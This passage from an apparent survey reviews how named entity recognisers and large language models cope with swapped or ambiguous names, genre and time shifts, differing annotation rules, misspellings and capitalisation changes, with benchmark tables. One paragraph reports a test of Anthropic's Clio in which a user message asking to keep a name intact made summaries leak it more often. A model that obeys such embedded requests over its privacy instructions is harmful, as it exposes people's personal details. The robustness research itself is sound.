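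The drop to 63.4 therefore does not measure how systems perform on unfamiliar names in ordinary text. The test that produced it falls between a fixed edit and an adversarial search, as those terms were used earlier.

How the replacement names were selected also affects what the result means. If a system misreads a name on its own but gets it right in a sentence, the sentence must have helped. RoBERTa-CRF still identified the exact words and type of about 63 per cent of the replacement names, so by that reasoning it was using context a good deal. However, a bare name is a strange input for a recogniser trained on full sentences, so failing on it does not prove that the name carried no useful information.

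The two kinds of change also differ in size. The team replaced 93 per cent of the names but only about two context words per sentence, which leaves most of the clues around a name intact. Even a system that relied equally on names and context would probably lose less performance from the context changes.

Some individual errors still show a failure to use context. In one altered sentence, which introduces "A.A. Sidhu, a host of Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", RoBERTa-CRF marked the broadcaster as a person, although "a host of" does not usually come before a person's name. Other errors are harder to blame on the model. In a sentence about the first working day after New Year, the program substituted "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State", and the model picked out only "Czech".

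### Random strings in place of names

A more drastic way to remove internal evidence is to replace names with strings that don't look like names of any type. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2020) did this on ACE2005, a dataset that also marks descriptions and pronouns, such as "the president" and "he", when they refer to an entity. The study altered both the training and test text and trained a new BERT-CRF on each version. Its results therefore show what such a system can learn without normal names, and they avoid the mismatch between training and test text that affects most of the other experiments.

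In one version, every distinct name got its own random string, so "Putin" always became "the united". This removed any resemblance between names of the same type, but the system could still memorise the strings. F1 fell from 81.76 to 62.28. In the other version, every mention got a new random string, so one "Putin" became "the united" and the next "which girl". The system could then learn only from context, and F1 fell to 51.58.

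Without name patterns, the system still did well on strings from its training data, with a precision of 82 and a recall of 76. On strings it had not seen, precision was 38 and recall 47, compared with 73 and 79 for unseen mentions in the unaltered data. The ability to handle new names therefore depends heavily on their resemblance to old ones, and less on understanding sentences than it appears. This is one reason why recognisers lose accuracy on new kinds of text.

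Lin and colleagues also conclude that repeated names make a system less likely to learn from context. The system trained with a fresh string for every mention did better on unseen strings, with a precision of 49 and a recall of 54. They argue that it had nothing to memorise and so had to learn from the surrounding words. The idea is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because nearly all mentions in the fresh-string version count as unseen, including frequent and easy ones, while only the rarer ones do in the other version.

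Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, object to random swaps altogether. In "James won the league", the name is the only clue to the type, since either a player or a club can win a league. If you replace "James" with a random string or a name of another type, a reader can no longer work out the original tag. The edit then does not strictly preserve the label, and the recogniser is marked wrong for failing to guess it. They add that random word sequences look nothing like the text on which BERT was pretrained.

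Lin and colleagues accept that some of their altered sentences are ambiguous, but reply that real text often is too. Someone who writes that "La La Land" is great gives no hint that it is a film, so a reader has to know. This is a fair defence of the experiment as evidence of how much recognisers need to know names. But the ambiguous sentences do not help to show that recognisers ignore context, because their context does not indicate what kind of thing the name refers to.

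### A test in which the context decides

To address their own objection, Ghaddar and colleagues built NRB (name regularity bias) from real Wikipedia sentences in which nearby words determine the entity's type but the name suggests a different one. For example, in "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", Obama is a Japanese city.

The test sentences come from Wikipedia articles linked from disambiguation pages, which list the different things that share a name. "Bromwich", for instance, leads to a town, a football club and a rugby player. The articles yielded about 440,000 occurrences of such names, and a sentence was kept only if it passed two automatic checks. Stanford's recogniser had to label the name wrongly, with a confidence above 0.85. A simple context-only tagger, which replaces the name with a blank and picks the type that best fits the words next to it, had to label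 it correctly by a clear margin. A person then reviewed the results and removed 1.3 per cent, leaving 5,275 sentences, each with one single-word name to label.

A control set of 5,192 sentences uses the same names in their expected sense, such as Obama the president. The Stanford recogniser had labelled all of these correctly, while the context tagger had only a slight preference for the right type. If a recogniser does well on the control set and badly on NRB, unfamiliarity with Wikipedia cannot be the reason. These are the scores after training on CoNLL-2003:

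| System | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

All five systems scored within about a point of each other on the standard test, but their scores on NRB spanned 48 points. Flair had the best score on the standard test and the worst on NRB. The systems found the boundaries of the names almost perfectly, scoring above 99, so their errors were in the type they assigned. Training on the larger OntoNotes made no difference to the fine-tuned models and raised the others' scores by only three to six points.

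The selection of sentences affects these results, as it did RockNER's. The sentences make up little more than 1 per cent of the occurrences that the team collected, and each was included because another recogniser had confidently failed on it. Flair's score of 27.6 therefore doesn't mean that it ignores context in most sentences. The selection also puts any system that resembles Stanford's at a disadvantage. But the second check guarantees that nearby words are enough to give the answer, which neither RockNER nor the random strings can guarantee, so this is the best evidence of the four for name regularity bias in the strict sense.

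Some invented numbers show how such a bias can survive training. Suppose that in news text "Obama" is 200 times as likely to be a person as a place, and that the recogniser has learned to treat "is located in" as 50 times as likely after a place as after a person. The odds of a person are

200 × 1/50 = 4

so it chooses person, by 4 to 1. A reader knows that people are practically never "located in" a prefecture and might put the second factor at 10,000, which makes the odds 50 to 1 in favour of a place. On ordinary news both factors give the right answer nearly every time, because the name and the context agree. The training data therefore contains little that would push the factor from 50 towards 10,000.

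Ghaddar and colleagues attribute BERT's advantage to its pretraining on predicting hidden words, which trained it to rely on context. Fine-tuning for a short time at a low learning rate leaves much of that reliance in place. When they fine-tuned a BERT whose layers had random starting weights, its NRB score fell to the level of the LSTM systems. Having BERT's vectors as input isn't enough, since the table shows that feeding them into a BiLSTM-CRF gave only 38.3.

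This seems to conflict with the experiment in which context-only BERT scored below the context-only BiLSTM on CoNLL-2003, but the tasks differ. In that experiment, BERT had to predict whether a hidden word was a name, and most of the hidden words were not. In NRB, the model can see a capitalised name and only has to determine its type.

### Training recognisers to use the context

Ghaddar and colleagues tried three changes to training, none of which needs new annotated text. The simplest adds copies of training sentences with a name replaced by BERT's mask token, so the model can infer the name's type only from context. They did this for names with at least three ordinary words on one side. Another change freezes the lower half of BERT during fine-tuning, to preserve what it learned about context in pretraining.

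The third change leaves the name visible but makes it unreliable. For most names with enough context, the program picks a wrong type at random and adds a vector to the name's input:

x′ = x + e(t → t′)

Here x is the input vector of a word in the name, t is its true type and t′ is the wrong one. There is one noise vector e for each ordered pair of types, so three types need six vectors. Training adjusts these vectors so that an extra output layer predicts the wrong type, t′, from the noisy input. At the same time, it adjusts the rest of the network to still predict the right type, t. The more the noise makes "New York" resemble a person, the more the network has to rely on the words next to it. The noise is added only during training.

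| BERT-large trained on CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.8 | 75.6 |
| Masked copies | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Lower half frozen | 92.7 | 83.1 |
| Learned noise | 92.7 | 86.1 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 |

Together the changes removed more than half of the errors on NRB without measurably lowering the score on the standard test. Case augmentation, by contrast, usually lowers scores slightly on ordinary text. But the changes don't raise the standard score either, so developers have no reason to adopt them based on that test. For the BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo, masking and noise raised the NRB score from 31.7 to 45.7, still far below that of an ordinary BERT.

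The team repeated the work in seven other languages with machine-translated versions of NRB. Together, the three changes improved the fine-tuned model's score in every language, by between 3 points in Finnish and 10 in Afrikaans. On a CoNLL-2003 test set with randomly permuted names, BERT-large scored 25.5 after ordinary training and 38.6 with the three changes. The team objects to such tests, so the low scores mean little, but the gain suggests that the training helps on more than NRB.

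In the RockNER experiments, Lin and colleagues tried less demanding methods on RoBERTa-CRF. The most effective was random masking, which replaces each letter of a name in the training text with a random letter and keeps the pattern of capitals. It raised the score on new names from 63.4 to 66.3 and the score on the original test from 92.4 to 92.6. Swapping names between training sentences gave 64.7 on new names but lowered the score on the original test by a point. These gains are much smaller than those on NRB, perhaps because many RockNER sentences, like "James won the league", do not give enough context to determine the name's type.

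### Large language models

Large language models have seen far more names than any of these systems, but swapping names still affects them. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost accuracy on the related task of finding relations between entities when names were replaced.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested NER with seventeen kinds of small edit to Wikipedia sentences, using about a hundred sentences for each. One kind replaced names, and some common nouns, with equivalents from regions such as Central Asia, Oceania and Latin America. This edit had the largest effect on every model tested. It changed a sentence's F1 by an average of 22 points for GPT-5, 26 for Claude 3.5 and 28 for DeepSeek R1, about the same as the 25 points for a fine-tuned BERT.

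But this measure counts improvements and losses alike, and in most cases the models did better with the unfamiliar names. Entity switching had shown the opposite for Vietnamese and Indonesian names in 2020. The models may have done better partly because the researchers discarded rewritten sentences that annotators were unsure how to label, which could have made the rewritten set easier than the original. The result still shows that the choice of name strongly affects these models' scores, whether it raises or lowers them.

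Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested directly for name regularity bias in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* They collected about 12,000 real personal names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as "Albanir" (Albania) and "Adomite" (the mineral adamite). They placed each name in five short texts and asked twelve language models to find the personal information. The table gives recall for five of these models and for Flair, an older system.

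| System | Common names | All ambiguous names | Mineral-like names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 72 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 80 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 81 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 86 | 58 |
| Flair | 97 | 83 | 41 |

Flair, a recogniser from 2019, did better than most of the large models. The models usually treated a name as the thing it resembled. They tended to label organisation-like names as organisations and often omitted mineral-like names from their answers.

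It is less clear that the models were ignoring the context, because the researchers deliberately chose texts that would suit either a person or a thing, such as one that begins by reporting "traces of Adomite" at a work site. In a survey of 204 people, respondents recognised only 66 per cent of a selection of the names that models often missed, and 33 per cent of the mineral-like ones. They also mistook 40 per cent of the genuine places, minerals and other things for people. These texts are closer to "James won the league" than to "X abdicated the throne", and they mainly test which label a model defaults to when the sentence fits more than one.

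A program that protects privacy is safer if it assumes a doubtful name belongs to a person, and a prompt can encourage it to do so. When Pham and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider unusual words as possible names and gave it one example, its recall rose from 78 to 95 per cent. The example closely resembled the test items, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

They also tested part of Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models without exposing personal details. Clio instructs Claude to leave names out of its summaries. In simulated conversations, 3.9 per cent of the summaries contained the ambiguous name. When the user's message also asked for the name to stay intact, the figure rose to 18.2 per cent for ambiguous names but stayed at 7.6 per cent for common names.

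Newer models do much better. After the paper's acceptance, the team ran Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which found 92 to 93 per cent of the ambiguous names and reported almost no false ones. They write that such models may have closed the gap and that the benchmark needs to become harder. Since the texts do not make the entity type clear, the improvement could come from knowing more rare surnames, or from a stronger tendency to label names as people, as much as from closer reading. Running the same models on NRB, where the nearby words do make the type clear, would help distinguish these explanations.

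## Loss of accuracy on new kinds of text and on misspelt text

Tests that swap names or insert random strings change one part of a sentence whose correct labels are already known. In practice, a recogniser gets entirely new text. If a developer trains one on news from 1996 and runs it on recent tweets, the style, names and period all change, and the people who labelled the tweets may have followed different rules. The drop in F1 combines the effects of all these differences. To separate them, researchers need comparisons in which, as far as possible, only one thing changes.

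| Component | How to measure it apart from the others |
|---|---|
| Genre and style | Train and test within each genre, with the same annotation rules and the same amount of training data |
| Unseen names | Score the names that occur in the training text separately from those that do not |
| Annotation rules | Tag the same text under two sets of rules |
| Passage of time | Build a later test set from the same source under the same rules |

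The components still overlap a little. A later test set also contains more unseen names, for example.

### Genre and the amount of training text

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, compared Stanford NER, CRFSuite and SENNA on seven datasets of news, broadcasts, telephone calls, web text and tweets. The first two recognisers are linear CRFs, and SENNA is a neural network that uses pretrained word vectors. They kept only the labels for people, locations and organisations to make the datasets comparable.

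OntoNotes is the best corpus for testing whether genre affects accuracy, because all its parts follow the same annotation rules. The table gives Stanford NER's F1 on each part under three kinds of training. The "equal data" column uses training sets cut to 321 names each, the number in the smallest dataset.

| Part of OntoNotes | Names in its training set | Own genre, all data | Own genre, equal data | Trained on newswire |
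|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 33,676 | 82.8 | 41.3 | – |
| Broadcast news | 8,316 | 85.8 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Magazines | 5,853 | 80.7 | 55.2 | 45.6 |
| Broadcast conversation | 5,526 | 72.5 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Web text | 3,850 | 60.5 | 38.4 | 62.2 |
| Telephone calls | 856 | 54.1 | 40.6 | 62.5 |

Scores with all the data were 22 points higher on newswire than on web text and 29 points higher than on telephone calls, but these gaps shrank to three points and less than one point when each kind of text had the same amount of data. Much of the apparent difficulty of informal language therefore comes from a shortage of tagged examples. With equal data, the score on one of the Twitter datasets was 42.7, slightly higher than on OntoNotes newswire, although the Twitter annotators followed different rules.

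The last column shows that genre is a poor guide to how well training carries over. Recognisers did better on web text and telephone calls when trained on newswire than when trained on the same genre, presumably because the newswire set is so much larger. Scores fell by 38 points on broadcast news and 35 on magazines, although both are edited and seem closer to newswire than telephone calls are. Augenstein and colleagues do not explain this. Broadcast news and magazines both repeat the same names often, which would help a recogniser trained on them, but broadcast conversation repeats names almost as often as broadcast news and lost only three points.

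### Names absent from the training text

Augenstein and colleagues also split the names in each test set into those that occur in the corresponding training set and those that do not. The table gives Stanford NER's recall on each group when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. MSM 2013 and Ritter are Twitter datasets, and ACE is the dataset used in the experiment with random strings.

| Test set | Share of names unseen | Recall, seen names | Recall, unseen names |
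|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 50% | 94 | 79 |
| OntoNotes newswire | 45% | 94 | 66 |
| MSM 2013 | 69% | 78 | 54 |
| Ritter | 75% | 80 | 20 |
| ACE weblogs | 85% | 78 | 13 |

Tweets have more unseen names than news, and the recogniser also finds a smaller share of them. A short calculation separates the two effects for CoNLL-2003 and the Ritter tweets. Weighting each group by its share gives a recall of about 87 for CoNLL-2003 and 35 for the tweets, a gap of 52 points. If half of the names in the tweets were unseen, as in CoNLL-2003, and recall within each group stayed the same, recall on the tweets would be

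0.50 × 80 + 0.50 × 20 = 50

The larger share of unseen names therefore accounts for about 15 of the 52 points. Most of the rest comes from recall on unseen names falling from 79 to 20.

Part of that drop is again due to training size. The CoNLL-2003 training set has 20,061 names and the Ritter set has 816, so the recogniser had far fewer examples for learning what names in general look like and where they occur. When the team cut the CoNLL-2003 training set to 321 names, Stanford NER's F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set fell from 87.1 to 54.6.

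The paper also reports that SENNA had the smallest gap between seen and unseen names. This result is unreliable, because SENNA's scores for unseen names in most of OntoNotes and in MSM 2013 are identical to Stanford NER's scores for seen names, which looks like a copying error.

Developers can choose between training sets by building a lookup table of names and their usual labels from each one, which takes minutes. When a table built from another dataset did better than one built from the target's own training set, a recogniser trained on that other dataset usually did better too.

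### Names that are new to everyone

The WNUT17 contest focused on unseen names. In *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues (2017) give the example of the tweet "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!" The word "kktny" is short for the television series *Kourtney and Kim Take New York*, and the organisers write that even human experts find it hard to spot and identify.

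*On Checking Robustness on Named Entity Recognition with Pre-trained Transformers Models* (García-Pablos, Mandravickaitė and Veršinskienė, 2023) reports that the dataset uses 1,000 tweets for training, YouTube comments for development, and text from Reddit and StackExchange for testing. The organisers removed common entities from the development and test sets, so a recogniser gains little by memorising names. They also scored each distinct name once, however often it occurred, to keep a few frequent names from dominating the result.

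The best entries in 2017 had an F1 of about 40. In 2023, García-Pablos and colleagues got 48.3 with mDeBERTa, a multilingual transformer, without designing any features for the task. The low scores reflect not only new names but also the small training set and the different source of the test set. Names like "kktny" also make the highest realistic score well below 100.

### News from 1996 and news from 2020

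Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a modern version of the CoNLL-2003 test set to isolate the effect of time. Nearly all of the original set comes from Reuters articles of 5 to 7 December 1996, so they collected Reuters articles from the same three days in 2020 and matched the total length. They tagged the new articles by the original rules, with some of the 1996 articles mixed in as a check. Their tags for the 1996 articles scored 95.46 against the original tags, so they evidently interpreted the rules much as the original annotators had.

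They then trained more than twenty recognisers on the original training set and tested them on both sets of news.

| System | 1996 news | 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.00 | 72.57 |
| Stanford NER | 88.28 | 76.58 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 92.36 | 87.08 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 |
| BERT-large | 91.77 | 89.93 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.71 | 93.30 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 92.59 | 93.21 |
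| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 |

RoBERTa, LUKE and T5 lost no accuracy on the 2020 news, although all three had learned the task from articles 24 years older. LUKE is a relative of RoBERTa designed for tasks involving entities, and T5 is a language model that repeats the sentence with tags around the names. The BiLSTM-CRF lost 18 points. This difference was hard to predict from the standard 1996 test, on which the BiLSTM-CRF scored less than two points below RoBERTa-large. Across all the systems, each extra point on the 1996 test was associated with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 test.

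Researchers had been tuning systems on the same test set for almost two decades, which could also explain a drop on new text. To check, Liu and Ritter shuffled the articles of CoNLL-2003 into new training and test sets. Systems fitted too closely to the old test articles should have done worse on the new test set, but nearly all did better. This is reasonable evidence against overfitting, although they tried only one random split, and such a split puts articles about the same events in both sets, which may have made the new test easier.

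The age of the pretraining text mattered more. Liu and Ritter pretrained ELMo again on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of a corpus that ended around 2011. Its score on the 2020 news rose from 87.08 to 90.79, while its score on the 1996 news fell by only 0.25. The tagged examples were the same in both cases, so outdated word representations caused part of the loss.

They conclude that this kind of drift is the main reason why systems differ. The results for RoBERTa make that doubtful. They continued its pretraining on news from a single year, for each year from 2007 to 2019, and then trained it on CoNLL-2003. The 2007 version scored 92.85 on the 2020 news and the 2019 version scored 93.25, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. RoBERTa had seen fairly recent text before this experiment, which may have hidden some of the effect. But BERT-large had also seen text from as late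 as 2018 and still lost nearly two points. A model's design, its size and the amount of pretraining text probably matter at least as much as the date of that text.

### When the labels follow different rules

Stanford NER scored 87.1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set when trained on CoNLL-2003, but 53.5 when trained on OntoNotes newswire. Both datasets are newswire, so a change of genre cannot explain the 34-point loss. New names do not explain it well either, because the recogniser trained on OntoNotes found only 43 per cent of the names it had seen in training, but 53 per cent of those it had not.

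Augenstein and colleagues suggest that unseen names did better because many of them occur in cricket reports, in very regular contexts. Differences in the labels seem just as likely to be responsible. A recogniser that has often seen "Philadelphia" labelled as a place is more likely to mislabel it in a sports table, where it means a team, than one that has never seen the name.

Stanford NER scored about 12 points lower on 2020 news than on news from 24 years earlier, with the same annotation rules. CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes newswire are less than 24 years apart, so time probably accounts for no more than a third of the 34-point drop. The other 20 or so points come from different annotation rules and from peculiarities of the sources, such as the many sports tables in CoNLL-2003. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different sets of entity types.

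Annotation rules still affect the scores of current recognisers. The GLiNER models in *The Million-Label NER*, which had no training on CoNLL-2003, scored far below systems fine-tuned on it. A likely cause is that the name "miscellaneous" alone does not show what the CoNLL annotators meant by it. The edited news can hardly have been too difficult, because the models did better on tweets.

### Spelling mistakes

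Náplava and colleagues tested how spelling mistakes affect recognisers by adding artificial errors, modelled on real ones, to clean test sentences. They first counted how often each kind of error occurred in expert-corrected writing by students, language learners and internet users. A program then added errors at the same rates, or at higher or lower ones. The errors included wrong letters, wrong endings, wrong capitals, missing spaces and misplaced words. Inside names, the program used only errors that left the number of words unchanged, so the original tags still fitted.

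Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of edited words, up to the highest rate tested, 30 per cent. The English learners' writing had errors in about 11 per cent of its words, and the native students' in about 5 per cent. The number of errors mostly mattered more than the kind, but wrong capitals were especially harmful to NER, most clearly when the program imitated Czech internet discussions.

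A proportional fall in accuracy is much milder than the steep drop on lower-cased text. Typing errors affect words at random and leave most names and most of the words around them intact, whereas lower-casing removes the same clue from every name.

The team compared two remedies, training on text with added errors and running a separate spelling and grammar corrector before the recogniser. The corrector worked better for NER, probably because the tagged training sets are too small for a model to learn the task and the errors together. Both remedies lowered accuracy on clean text and became worthwhile only above a certain error rate, which was at most about 5 per cent. A corrector may therefore help little with writing as clean as the native students'.

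Misspellings reduce accuracy partly because of how some transformers split words. mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, splits "puppeteer" into "pu", "ppet" and "eer", and a single wrong letter can produce quite different pieces. CANINE, a transformer that reads individual characters, avoids this problem because a wrong letter changes only one item of its input.

García-Pablos and colleagues compared CANINE with mBERT and mDeBERTa, both of which use subword tokens. They changed the capitalisation of words with a probability of 10 per cent, and duplicated, removed, replaced or swapped letters with a probability of 5 per cent. The table gives F1 on the clean text and on text with both kinds of error.

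| Model | CoNLL English | CoNLL Spanish | CoNLL Dutch | WNUT17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANINE | 90.1 → 87.8 | 85.7 → 83.5 | 87.8 → 81.8 | 41.3 → 33.2 |
| mBERT | 90.7 → 85.5 | 87.1 → 80.1 | 90.4 → 81.3 | 44.1 → 35.2 |
| mDeBERTa | 88.3 → 83.3 | 88.2 → 84.6 | 92.2 → 86.6 | 48.3 → 41.6 |

CANINE lost the least accuracy in English and Spanish news. Changes to capitals alone lowered its score by only 0.6 points in English, compared with 2.9 for mBERT. But mDeBERTa had the highest score on the noisy text in three of the four datasets, because it started with higher scores. For a developer who wants accuracy, the final score matters more than the size of the drop, and by that measure reading characters helped only in English news.

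These losses are small partly because the team trained each model on text with the same kinds of error as the test text. They measure how much the errors reduce accuracy even when a recogniser has been trained on similar ones. A recogniser trained only on clean text would probably lose more accuracy.

### Aviation maintenance records

These experiments suggest that superficial differences can lower scores more than new content does, but only when they affect the whole text. Scattered errors lowered the scores of García-Pablos and colleagues' models by two to nine points, but both CRFs that Augenstein and colleagues trained on OntoNotes newswire scored 0 on the broadcast news in ACE, where every name is in lower case. Stanford NER scored 41.6 there after training on the same kind of text, so the names were hard but not impossible to find. Different labelling rules can also lower scores by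 20 points or more, whereas 24 years of new names and events did not lower the best systems' scores. On tweets, however, unfamiliar names and a lack of tagged examples seem to matter more than capitals, since mixed-case training improved scores by only a few points.

The records in *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* combine most of these difficulties. They are aircraft incident reports averaging about 17 words, written in capitals and full of abbreviations, and some break off mid-word. The researchers tagged the same 100 records under five sets of rules, including their own maintenance rules, which also count aircraft parts, phases of flight and equipment failures as entities. This makes it possible to calculate what a perfect recogniser following each standard set of rules would score against the maintenance rules, ignoring entity types.

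| Rules | Entities in the 100 records | F1 of a perfect recogniser against the maintenance rules |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 44 | 13 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 61 | 18 |
| ACE Phase 1 | 122 | 28 |
| ACE 2005 | 195 | 38 |
| Maintenance rules | 509 | 100 |

The best score by a real system against the maintenance rules was 35, from PL-Marker, a BERT-based system trained on ACE 2005. Flawless tagging under the ACE rules would score only three points higher. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the different definitions of an entity, and a better recogniser of the same kind could hardly reduce it.

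Testing a model under the labelling rules it was trained on shows how hard the text itself is. The version of Flair trained on CoNLL-2003 has a published score of 94.09 on that dataset, but it scored 42 on the records under the CoNLL rules. Ignoring errors in the type of name raised this only to 44, so its main problem was finding the names. Under the OntoNotes rules, the best model in Stanza, another open-source toolkit, scored 64, while a different Stanza model scored 23. With only 44 or 61 names to find, a few lucky or unlucky guesses can move these scores by several points.

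NLTK scored 27 against the maintenance rules, the highest of the four general toolkits, although it labelled everything it found an organisation. Those rules ignore types and accept phrases such as "cargo door", so a program that marks words freely scores higher. Under the ACE Phase 1 rules, with types included, the same output scored 1.

The records cannot show how much of Flair's loss is due to the capitals and how much to the abbreviations and technical vocabulary. Running Flair again on the same 100 records with normal capitals would measure this directly, but the researchers deliberately left the text unchanged.

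## Letter case and small edits in large language models

The recognisers that performed very poorly on lower-cased text were trained on news with ordinary capitals. Large language models learn from far more varied text, including chats and comments written without capitals, so there is good reason to expect them to cope better. There is little evidence on whether they do, and nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of an LLM's tagging of CoNLL-2003 or OntoNotes as written and entirely in lower case. One study changed the case of single words and found that capitals still affected the answers. The rest of the evidence comes from misspelt text or from tasks other than NER.

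### What is different about language models

The older recognisers treated a lowercase first letter as evidence against a name even in text without capitals. A model trained on billions of words both with and without capitals can learn when that clue applies, as some of the older systems did from mixed-case training. But most published text has ordinary capitals, so an LLM also learns from pretraining that capitals are a sign of a name.

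As with cased BERT, the same word in another case can become different tokens, which the model has to learn to connect. Most LLMs build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding or a similar method. The procedure starts from single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common strings therefore become single tokens. "Baghdad" is much more common in print than "baghdad" or "BAGHDAD", so a model might have one token for the first and only fragments for the others, such as "bag", "hd" and "ad". (The actual pieces differ from model to model.)

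Some evidence suggests that smaller networks learn to connect the capitalised and lower-case spellings of a word. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) examined search systems that are built on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT and turn a text into a list of tokens from the vocabulary. When an input token had a capital, the systems produced a lower-case token more often than a capitalised one. This is weak evidence, because lower-case tokens made up the vast majority of the output anyway.

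Unlike the older recognisers, an LLM that works from a prompt also has not been trained on neatly capitalised, tagged sentences, or at least not for entity recognition. Fine-tuned LLMs don't have this advantage. The eight that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes learned from the same capitalised sentences as the older recognisers, and may have come to depend on capitalisation in the same way.

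Scores also vary with the prompt, even when the text is unchanged. In *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), Aya Expanse 32B scored 61.46 on CoNLL-2003 when it listed the names in JSON, a structured format, and 67.42 when it repeated the sentence with the names marked. Adding five worked examples raised the second score to 74.86. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports scores from 75.1 to 85.0 for one open model, GPT-OSS, on part of CoNLL-2003, depending on the prompt. Because changing the prompt can shift scores by about ten points, a test of robustness has to keep it fixed.

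### Changing the case of single words

Otmakhova and colleagues, whose tests with unfamiliar names came up earlier, also changed capitals in about a hundred Wikipedia sentences. "Battlefield 3" became "battlefield 3", "Michael Phelps" became "MICHAEL Phelps", an ordinary word gained a capital, as in "Hinckley did not Hit Reagan", or the letters of a word alternated, as in "pRoFeSsOr". For each model they calculated

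U = 100 × (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where oᵢ is the F1 on the original sentence i, mᵢ is the F1 on the altered version (both from 0 to 1), and N is the number of sentences. A U of 10 could mean that ten sentences in a hundred went from perfect to completely wrong, or the reverse, or that many sentences changed slightly.

The table gives U for capitals and for spelling. The next column gives the smallest U from any of the seventeen edits, as a rough guide to how much a model's answers vary by chance. The last column is for capitals in school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

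| Model | Capitals, NER | Spelling, NER | Smallest of any edit, NER | Capitals, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 19.3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | – |
| T5, fine-tuned | 13.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | – |

For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama, changing capitals had a clear effect, two to four times that of a spelling mistake. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are harder to interpret because the researchers ran both models at their default setting, which picks words partly at random, so the same sentence can get different answers on different runs. GPT-5's score of 9.1 for changes to capitals is less than three points above its smallest score for any edit. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning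 models are less robust than others at NER, but this randomness could account for much of the difference.

When GPT-5 was told in the prompt what kind of change had been made, its U for capitals in NER fell from 9.1 to 5.4. With so few sentences, this drop could be due to chance, and the same warning did not consistently help across the other edits and tasks.

BERT scored only 0.9 for capitals, which is hard to believe for the cased version that the paper lists. An uncased version would explain this score and BERT's scores of exactly zero for capitals in two other tasks, but not its score of 15.2 in a task about pronouns.

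The table does not show how many points of F1 a current model would lose, because all five LLMs in it have newer successors and U combines gains with losses. It is also a poor guide to text with no capitals at all. A single lower-cased name in an otherwise normal sentence is misleading because the capitals around it suggest ordinary capitalization. In text that is entirely lower case, the lack of a capital gives no information about whether a word is a name. An LLM might therefore do better on "mark watney visited mars" than on "Mark Watney visited mars", or it might do worse because every capital is gone. Running a current model on three versions of the CoNLL-2003 test set with one fixed prompt would be a small experiment, since the set has only 3,453 sentences.

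### Misspelt names and untidy sentences

The earliest direct tests of spelling are from 2023. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the TextFlint toolkit to misspell the names in 2,676 sentences from CoNLL-2003. With three worked examples in the prompt, the score of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, fell from 60.08 to 49.94, and that of text-davinci-003 fell from 61.13 to 49.65. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo started lower and also lost about ten points. On OntoNotes, its score fell from 34.15 to 27.73.

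*Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (2023) reports a larger drop in slot filling, a related task in which a system labels the parts of a request, such as a destination or a date. Typos reduced ChatGPT's score from 71.43 to 40.65. These models are long out of date and scored poorly even on clean text, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

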